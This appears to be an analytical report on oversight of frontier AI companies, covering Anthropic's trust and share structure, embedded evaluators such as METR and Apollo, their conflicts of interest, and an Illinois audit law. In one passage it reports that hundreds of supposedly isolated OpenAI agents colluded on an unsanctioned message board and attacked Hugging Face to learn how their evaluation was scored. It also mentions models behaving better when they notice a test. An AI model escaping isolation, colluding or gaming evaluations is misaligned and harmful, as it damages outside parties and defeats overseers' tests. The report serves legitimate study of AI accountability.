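Paul Christiano is a promising choice for the Foundation because he has technical knowledge that most directors lack and has been willing to criticise the company. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. However, he once worked for OpenAI and has only one of several votes. His career also shows that OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's trustees and the government's advisers are drawn from the same small circle.

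### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic published the first full account of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. Its listing in November 2026 added new voting arrangements around the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock:

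| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

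The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects the other three. The founders' share can't lose its majority when Anthropic issues new stock. It lapses only if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders.

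The trustees' independence is partly financial. They own no Anthropic shares, take no part of its profits and are paid only for their time, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined them in 2026. The founders, by contrast, each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the remaining fifth would still be more than $4 billion each.

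According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms but, unlike most officials in Athens, can renew them without limit. The trustees choose new members by majority vote. The others could therefore drop a trustee who annoys them within a year, while a group that agrees could stay indefinitely. In practice turnover has been high, and by October 2026 only one of the five original trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, remained.

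The trustees must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing new trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve it for independent directors, but KSL explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. The trust's power has therefore helped the company put an executive on the committee that first hears about future trustees. The notice requirement does not give the committee a veto, and consulting the company could help trustees avoid a bad appointment. But it also gives management a chance to object privately to someone it expects to be difficult.

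### What it would take for the trust to stop something

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The trustees can't forbid it. In its filing Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. They would have to work through the board:

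1. The trustees learn of the danger in time.
2. A majority of them persuade the directors they elected to intervene, or replace those who refuse.
3. Those four directors outvote the other three and order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.
4. The founders, employees and investors accept the result.

Trustees have a right to advance notice of some major decisions, and loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary release might not trigger notice, so the trustees would have to learn of any danger from directors, staff or their own inquiries.

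The second and third steps need all four of the trust's seats, and the trust has not always filled them. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie in most cases. So for several months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. The trustees could have corrected this by appointing somebody. Zinner also notes that one of the four seats now needs additional approval, so the trustees cannot fill it alone.

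The trust's designers intended it to intervene rarely. In its 2023 account, Anthropic expected the trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme events. Directors who knew the trust could replace them were meant to take the public's interests more seriously without being told to. If this works, outsiders will have very little evidence of it, because they will see only that the board made sensible decisions, which could also happen with a trust that never challenged anyone.

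### Who can overrule the trust?

If nobody can change a trust like this, foolish or corrupt trustees could do lasting damage, but if shareholders can change it easily, the trustees can't defy them. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and provided three ways to amend it. The trustees can agree a change with the board or with the other shareholders, and sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders can make one without the trustees' consent.

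Oversight by a company's own board or trust drew the strongest criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written while the trust's terms were still secret, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. It also cited OpenAI as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match the written rules.

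Anthropic has since made more of the terms public. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz was still complaining that the trust's provisions were secret. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo found large blacked-out passages in the commercial contracts filed at the same time. Investors and critics can now read the trust's rules, but they can't see the trustees' discussions or any advice the company ignored.

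The criticism that the trust can be overruled still applies after the filing, though the filing changed who might overrule it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can do so. This is better than giving that power to any large group of investors, because founders and staff are more likely to care about the mission. But it is also convenient for management, because the trust's main task is to restrain the people who run Anthropic, and they need only their employees' support to overrule it.

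A defender could answer that somebody has to guard the trustees, and that requiring two groups to agree is a reasonable safeguard. That answer would be stronger if one of the groups had no financial interest in the result. Employees' special voting shares pay nothing, but employees commonly own ordinary shares too, which would lose value if a profitable model were delayed for a long time.

The balance of power will shift if most of the founders leave. Their special share will then lapse, and directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but describes it as better suited to good governance than to AI safety. The trustees' careers outside AI partly support that description.

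#### Courts and suppliers

Few people could take the trust or the company to court. The trust's legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. The general public, which the trust exists to protect, can't enforce it. By contrast, a charity controls OpenAI, so attorneys general can act for the public.

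Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can also sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. They need to hold 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. On the day Anthropic listed, 2% of its shares was worth about $35 billion, so listing made such a lawsuit possible for far more people. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision, had no personal conflict and reached a result that a sensible person could approve. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

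Even owners without votes may have influence. Amazon and Google each hold more than 13% of Anthropic in shares that carry almost no votes, but they also supply its computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion under its contracts for the year from October 2026, mostly for computing, and would still owe it if the trust's directors delayed an important model. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could probably afford a delay of some months. Zinner adds that the suppliers' having contractual rights doesn't prove that any of them has used them to pressure the company.

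### A trustee who joined the company

A ban on trustees owning shares can miss other conflicts of interest, such as a trustee leaving to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to join Anthropic as an executive. While he was a trustee, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Cuéllar now works for managers who answer to directors he helped oversee.

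As far as outsiders can tell, everyone followed the rules. Trustees could not own shares, and Cuéllar stepped down as a trustee before taking the job. But Anthropic's announcement mentions no waiting period and gives no start date for its discussions with him. Under a rule like section 208, he would have had to recuse himself from anything affecting Anthropic once the talks began, which would have left him with little to do as a trustee.

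There are sensible arguments for allowing such moves. Cuéllar had been a judge and had led a major research institution, so he was well qualified for a job dealing with governments. A strict ban might have kept him from joining the trust. Trustees also make few decisions and make them as a group, so each has less to offer the company than a patent examiner has to offer a law firm.

The stronger concern is that the remaining trustees now know Anthropic may hire a trustee, and that the job can come within months of joining the trust. This matters even if none of them wants such a job, because future candidates will know it too. A two-year ban on trustees working for Anthropic would do the company little harm, given how many other people it could hire. It would also make the ban on shareholdings more meaningful, since technology executives usually receive shares as part of their pay.

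### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have no equivalent of the Foundation or the trust. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation in which the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind has internal safety councils, whose members work for the company they advise.

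At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, so he can choose the whole board. Meta funds an Oversight Board of outside experts through a separate trust. The Oversight Board can overturn decisions to remove or keep individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it has no power over the release of AI models.

xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive and has long held most of the votes. A founder with that much control can ignore investors who want a dangerous product released quickly. But if the founder wants to release it, no other shareholder can replace the directors who agree.

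### Employees as a check

Employees sometimes have more power over an AI company than its directors do. They know what happens inside, and a developer would struggle to replace most of its researchers at once. But employees can also use this power to defeat oversight. In the OpenAI revolt of 2023, more than nine-tenths of the staff acted together to restore a chief executive whom the board had removed.

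Google's staff used similar pressure in 2018 to oppose Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition and around a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The contract was a fairly small piece of business, and Google had much less to lose than OpenAI's investors would have had in 2023. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over a larger cloud contract with Israel, and kept the contract.

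These cases suggest that employees succeed when many of them agree and the company has little to lose by giving way. Both conditions could be missing in a dispute over a dangerous model. Researchers often disagree about how serious a risk is, and a major release may be worth billions to the company, in which they own shares. The most worried employees may also leave one at a time, as Leike did, which removes the people most likely to object next time.

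In September 2026, Anthropic was planning to let employees' special shares break ties on some corporate questions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Employees lose these shares if they join a competitor, which stops rivals from gaining influence by hiring Anthropic's staff. The shares pay nothing, so a departing employee loses only a vote. Voting is safer than resigning for someone with a mortgage, provided managers can't find out how each person voted.

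An employee acting alone has fewer ways to warn the public. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some would have meant losing most of their savings. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists revealed it, and Altman said he was embarrassed. While the practice lasted, the people who knew most about the company's safety work had a strong financial reason not to tell its overseers, or anyone else, what they had seen.

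## How independent are the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies?

The outside evaluators now working inside AI companies are free to reach their own conclusions, but they depend on the companies for access. People in the field call them embedded evaluators because they work on the company's premises, with access that can approach an employee's. The company decides whether to let them in, what they may see and how much of their evidence they may publish. Some evaluators also share friends, donors or career prospects with the people they assess. Even so, embedded evaluators can tell the public things that directors keep confidential and that staff could lose their jobs for revealing.

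### From finished models to work on site

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses the harm a model can do inside the company long before its release. It also misses dangers that come from the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of a model. A model may also behave better when it notices a test.

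METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, got greater access in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw "chains of thought", the notes that models write while they work on a problem.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers. Apollo Research argues that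 nobody could have caught this by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since the agents escaped during one of OpenAI's own internal tests.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

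Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As Anthropic summarises it, this pledge is weaker than Amodei's, because a company could keep it with evaluators who never work inside the company. This difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this claim plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and that the programme falls short of it.

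### What the evaluators may see

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use these almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them equipment and a workspace. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

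OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training.

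The published terms for three of these arrangements are fairly detailed:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
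| Payment | METR refuses cash from developers | Apollo's general policy is to ask for a market-rate fee | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
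| Can the evaluator disclose that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are much tighter. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides, and it must also approve each person Transluce sends. Screening people for security problems and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it could also let a company turn away someone it expects to be difficult, much as factories in Gujarat could avoid strict auditors.

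Evaluators also have limited access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees with whom Apollo may speak. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees are unlikely to report a problem if the company will hear about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

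Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule makes some sense, since employees can be mistaken and a rumour could do a lot of damage. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

The arrangement has one clear advantage over ordinary outside testing. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access there too. The committee can halt a release but relies on company staff for most of its evidence, so a second source could make the committee considerably more useful.

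### Who controls the evidence?

Companies influence finished reports mainly by redacting them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

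Two weeks earlier, METR had published a report under terms that look much worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But their review was based only on a report Anthropic had written, so it contained fewer secrets. When evaluators see more, the company will want to remove more from their reports, even if it is acting in good faith.

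METR was at least allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The right stops a company from quietly deleting evidence and letting readers assume they have seen everything, but readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

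*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use. A deadline fixed in advance, like Project Zero's 90 days, is safer than a delay the company can request after reading the report, because by then it knows how embarrassing the findings are.

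Short contracts can leave an evaluator negotiating its next assessment while it reports on the current one. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI begins in early December and lasts six weeks. The two intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating with OpenAI for better access while it finishes its report on the company. Even without any threat, its staff could notice that a harsh report might make the negotiation harder.

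### The evaluators' own rules

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of twelve evaluation and research organisations. The signatories asked for at least five things:

- Evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find.
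- Several evaluation organisations at each company, with freedom to explain where they disagree.
- Publication of methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to redactions that have a time limit and protect specified interests such as security and intellectual property.
- Protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- The same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

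OpenAI's programme clearly meets only the request for several organisations. Its evaluators can't see what senior staff see, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in September, and his lab accepted weaker terms eight weeks later. Transluce published those terms and explained what was wrong with them, so accepting them wasn't hypocritical, but it suggests that an evaluator has little bargaining power when a company can choose someone else. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

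The letter also recommends the Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It includes a checklist for evaluators to disclose the terms they worked under and any conflicts of interest. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce has promised to use it at OpenAI.

METR also commits on its website to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing those that remain. Staff must write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. This is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance, except that METR applies the test to itself.

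The evaluators disagree about whether to take payment from the companies they assess. METR refuses it and relies on donors. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rejects fees that depend on the result and takes no separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company.

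Apollo's rules prevent a company from paying for a particular finding, but not from declining to hire Apollo again. METR avoids this problem by refusing fees, but it depends on a small number of rich donors instead. Apollo has also helped OpenAI test training methods meant to stop models from scheming. If its later assessments cover those methods, Apollo will partly be judging its own work, which accountants regard as a threat to independence even when no money is at stake.

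### Gyges's case against METR

The bluntest attack on embedded evaluation came from Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, within days of Amodei's essay. Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The argument rests on five claims, some stronger than others.

#### Social ties

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

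METR itself has disclosed these ties, but their effect on its reports is harder to establish. Although Chinese auditors were more lenient in their home cities, there is no similar evidence about AI evaluators, because no one has compared reports by METR staff who have friends at a company with reports by staff who don't.

#### Free use of models

METR refuses cash but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models. Gyges values these tokens at millions of dollars. METR confirms that companies have given it access and tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering".

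An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for that purpose are not a gift. Free tokens for METR's other research and engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to pay for them or do less work. METR could meet most of this objection by buying the tokens it uses for anything other than evaluation.

#### Donors with money in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient funded when it was called Open Philanthropy.

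Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient. But $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Coefficient had funded that programme. Gyges suspects everyone tacitly expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

Without that proof, the link from Anthropic's investors to METR is suggestive but indirect. The amount is still sizable for METR. If each of its roughly 35 employees cost $300,000 a year, $10 million would pay for all of them for about eleven months. A donor with Anthropic shares would also lose money if a METR report hurt the company. But a donor who wanted only to protect those shares would have little reason to fund an evaluator of Anthropic. The more likely danger is that donors choose evaluators who already think as they do, so nobody has to pressure the evaluators.

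#### Too few people

Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't follow everything a company that size does, but overseers are nearly always outnumbered. Nuclear plants, for example, commonly have only two resident inspectors. A small team can still do useful work if it can choose which records to examine and the company doesn't know in advance which ones it will choose.

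The claim has become stronger since Gyges made it. The six people METR has at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has since agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run as well. A developer that knows the team is overstretched can expect some problems to go unnoticed even if every evaluator is honest.

#### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

Gyges argues that regulation is real only if a company cannot opt out of it. METR's staff know that Anthropic could remove them if they caused too much trouble. This seems to me the most damaging of the five claims, because it would apply even to an evaluator with no friends in the industry and a neutral donor.

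Removing METR would do some harm to Anthropic's reputation, since Amodei made the promise publicly and journalists would ask what METR had found. Anthropic could narrow the team's access at the next review and attract far less attention. Narrowed access would be harder to hide if METR had to publish every request Anthropic refuses, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI.

### Job offers, old employers and a rival's investment

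In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman looks more closely at the rules and traces how people and money move between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. One METR board member, for instance, used to be a founding adviser at Transluce. Both organisations are assessing OpenAI, so the company has somewhat fewer independent checks than it has assessors.

His second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), describes gaps in AEF-1. One question on the checklist is whether any evaluator works for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals are often stricter. PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

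During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" on the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. But disclosure was a poor remedy. It is a crime for a US official to take a substantial part in a decision about a company while negotiating for a job there. METR could have taken the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began. It would have lost one person's work, but readers would not have had to wonder whether the talks affected the assessment.

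Bak-Coleman's examples of past employment are weaker. A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report doesn't mention the earlier job. Former employees may be fond of their old company, resent it or still own its shares. These would bias a report in different directions, and the shares matter most because a favorable report makes them worth more. Asking about recent jobs and remaining shares would add one line to the Forum's checklist.

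Bak-Coleman also raises Anthropic's investment in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, OpenAI's main competitor partly owns Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't forbid it. He adds that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Goodfire's links to OpenAI seem to matter more than a rival's stake in Goodfire, which would normally raise fears that an assessor will be too harsh or leak secrets. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also recounts a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that its founders care about things besides money. Still, the prospect of a future purchase is like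 a job offer to the whole organisation, and Goodfire is better described as a supplier of safety tools than as an overseer.

### A marriage and the Hugging Face investigation

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left the company to join METR.

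The dates resolve only part of the concern. Christiano must have discussed the seat with the Foundation before he accepted it, and the spokesperson's reply, as Curi reports it, doesn't cover when those discussions started. If they started after METR published its findings in August, they can't have influenced the investigation. Both spouses could settle this by declaring the date.

METR's findings don't seem to favour OpenAI, since they told the public that hundreds of the company's agents had taken part in an attack. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends is still fair, because the next investigator in the same position may find less and have more discretion over how to report it.

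### How good are the evaluators' replies?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that in such a small field, people from the leading developers are well suited to judging what models can do. This is a good reason to let METR hire a former Anthropic researcher, but a much weaker one for letting evaluators negotiate for jobs with the company they are assessing, accept free tokens or hold undisclosed shares, because banning those practices wouldn't shrink the pool of experts.

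METR's candour is a better defence, since critics learned about the friendships, the shared office and the job talks largely from METR itself. But disclosure works best when it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest, and it didn't prevent the job talks.

The best reply to doubts about the evaluators' independence is that METR has published findings the companies can't have liked. In March METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions, but called several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It published its reviews of both the early and revised versions of Anthropic's report so that readers could see what had changed. METR (2026) did the same for another Anthropic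 report in May.

METR published a more awkward criticism on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning that AI was taking over AI research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. Evaluators who were simply protecting the company would have found a reason to delay publication until December. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic's faster research alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

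Yet METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the overall risk was low. An honest evaluator would write that if the risk was low, but a sympathetic one might also write it if the risk was somewhat higher. The critical passages are good evidence that METR doesn't simply write whatever Anthropic wants, but they can't rule out a shared outlook that leads both to the same mistake.

### Does access matter more than independence?

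An evaluator has to notice a problem and then report it. Access mainly affects noticing, and independence mainly affects reporting. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider who tests only finished models notices 10% of serious problems and reports 95% of those, exposing 9.5% of the total. An embedded evaluator with friends at the company might notice 60% and report only half of those, which still exposes 30%. If the embedded evaluator were as independent as the outsider, they would expose 57%.

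On these figures, the public should prefer a compromised insider to an independent outsider. That broadly supports Mowshowitz, who welcomes OpenAI's programme while insisting that it breaks Altman's promise. But the comparison leaves out how people interpret a clean report. If the chance of a serious hidden problem was 20% beforehand, a clean report should lower it to about 10% if the insider is independent, but only to about 15% if the insider is compromised. Anyone who mistakes a compromised insider for an independent one will feel safer than they should, and a company could use that confidence to justify a release.

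Independence also matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring the danger. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Evaluators then have to rely on judgement, and state and federal bank examiners also differed most on matters of judgement. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Readers who can't see that evidence have to trust METR's interpretation.

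Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests leaving less to judgement by having developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, an evaluator could disprove the claim "Our monitors cover every internal use of this model" with a single counterexample. The company would still choose which claims to make, so evaluators would need to be free to investigate problems that no claim mentions. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if developers ignore the findings when they make decisions.

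Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, so she has an interest in how companies choose evaluators, but her point still holds. If a second team with different friends and donors repeated METR's tests on the same saved models, the public could learn whether METR's ties had affected its results, which disclosure by METR could not show.

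## Who should choose, pay and inspect the auditors of AI companies?

It is probably safest for a public body to choose the auditors, for all developers to pay them through a common fund, and for people outside the industry to re-examine their work. Embedded evaluators work inside AI companies only with the companies' permission. A law can fix this by making audits compulsory, but the first such law still lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor.

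### The first law that requires audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate.

The law's formal text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main terms on audits are:

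- Who needs one: a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must hire an auditor every year from 2028.
- Choice and payment: the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- Independence: neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- Access: the auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can make it work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
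- Publication: within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed.
- Penalties: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

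The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's reporting rules and its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore pass by following a framework that promises little. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which gives it some room to criticise weak ones.

The Illinois Act's independence requirement is narrow. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how long one auditor may serve the same developer. The report must list the auditors' conflicts of interest, so the Act relies on disclosure to address friendships, former jobs and hopes of future jobs.

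Nobody licenses the auditors, and the Illinois Act penalizes only developers, so an auditor who writes a false report faces no fine under it. State officials receive the redacted copy, and when they ask to see the report, the developer may keep the same redactions. Even Gujarat's old system let the regulator disqualify an auditor and limited how long each one could serve the same factory, while Illinois does neither.

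### How much can an audit establish?

The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI hardly has any yet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would tell readers how much an audit could have found:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
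|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, and some internal documents | Anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and testing records, safety documents and staff from several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
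| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites visited at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

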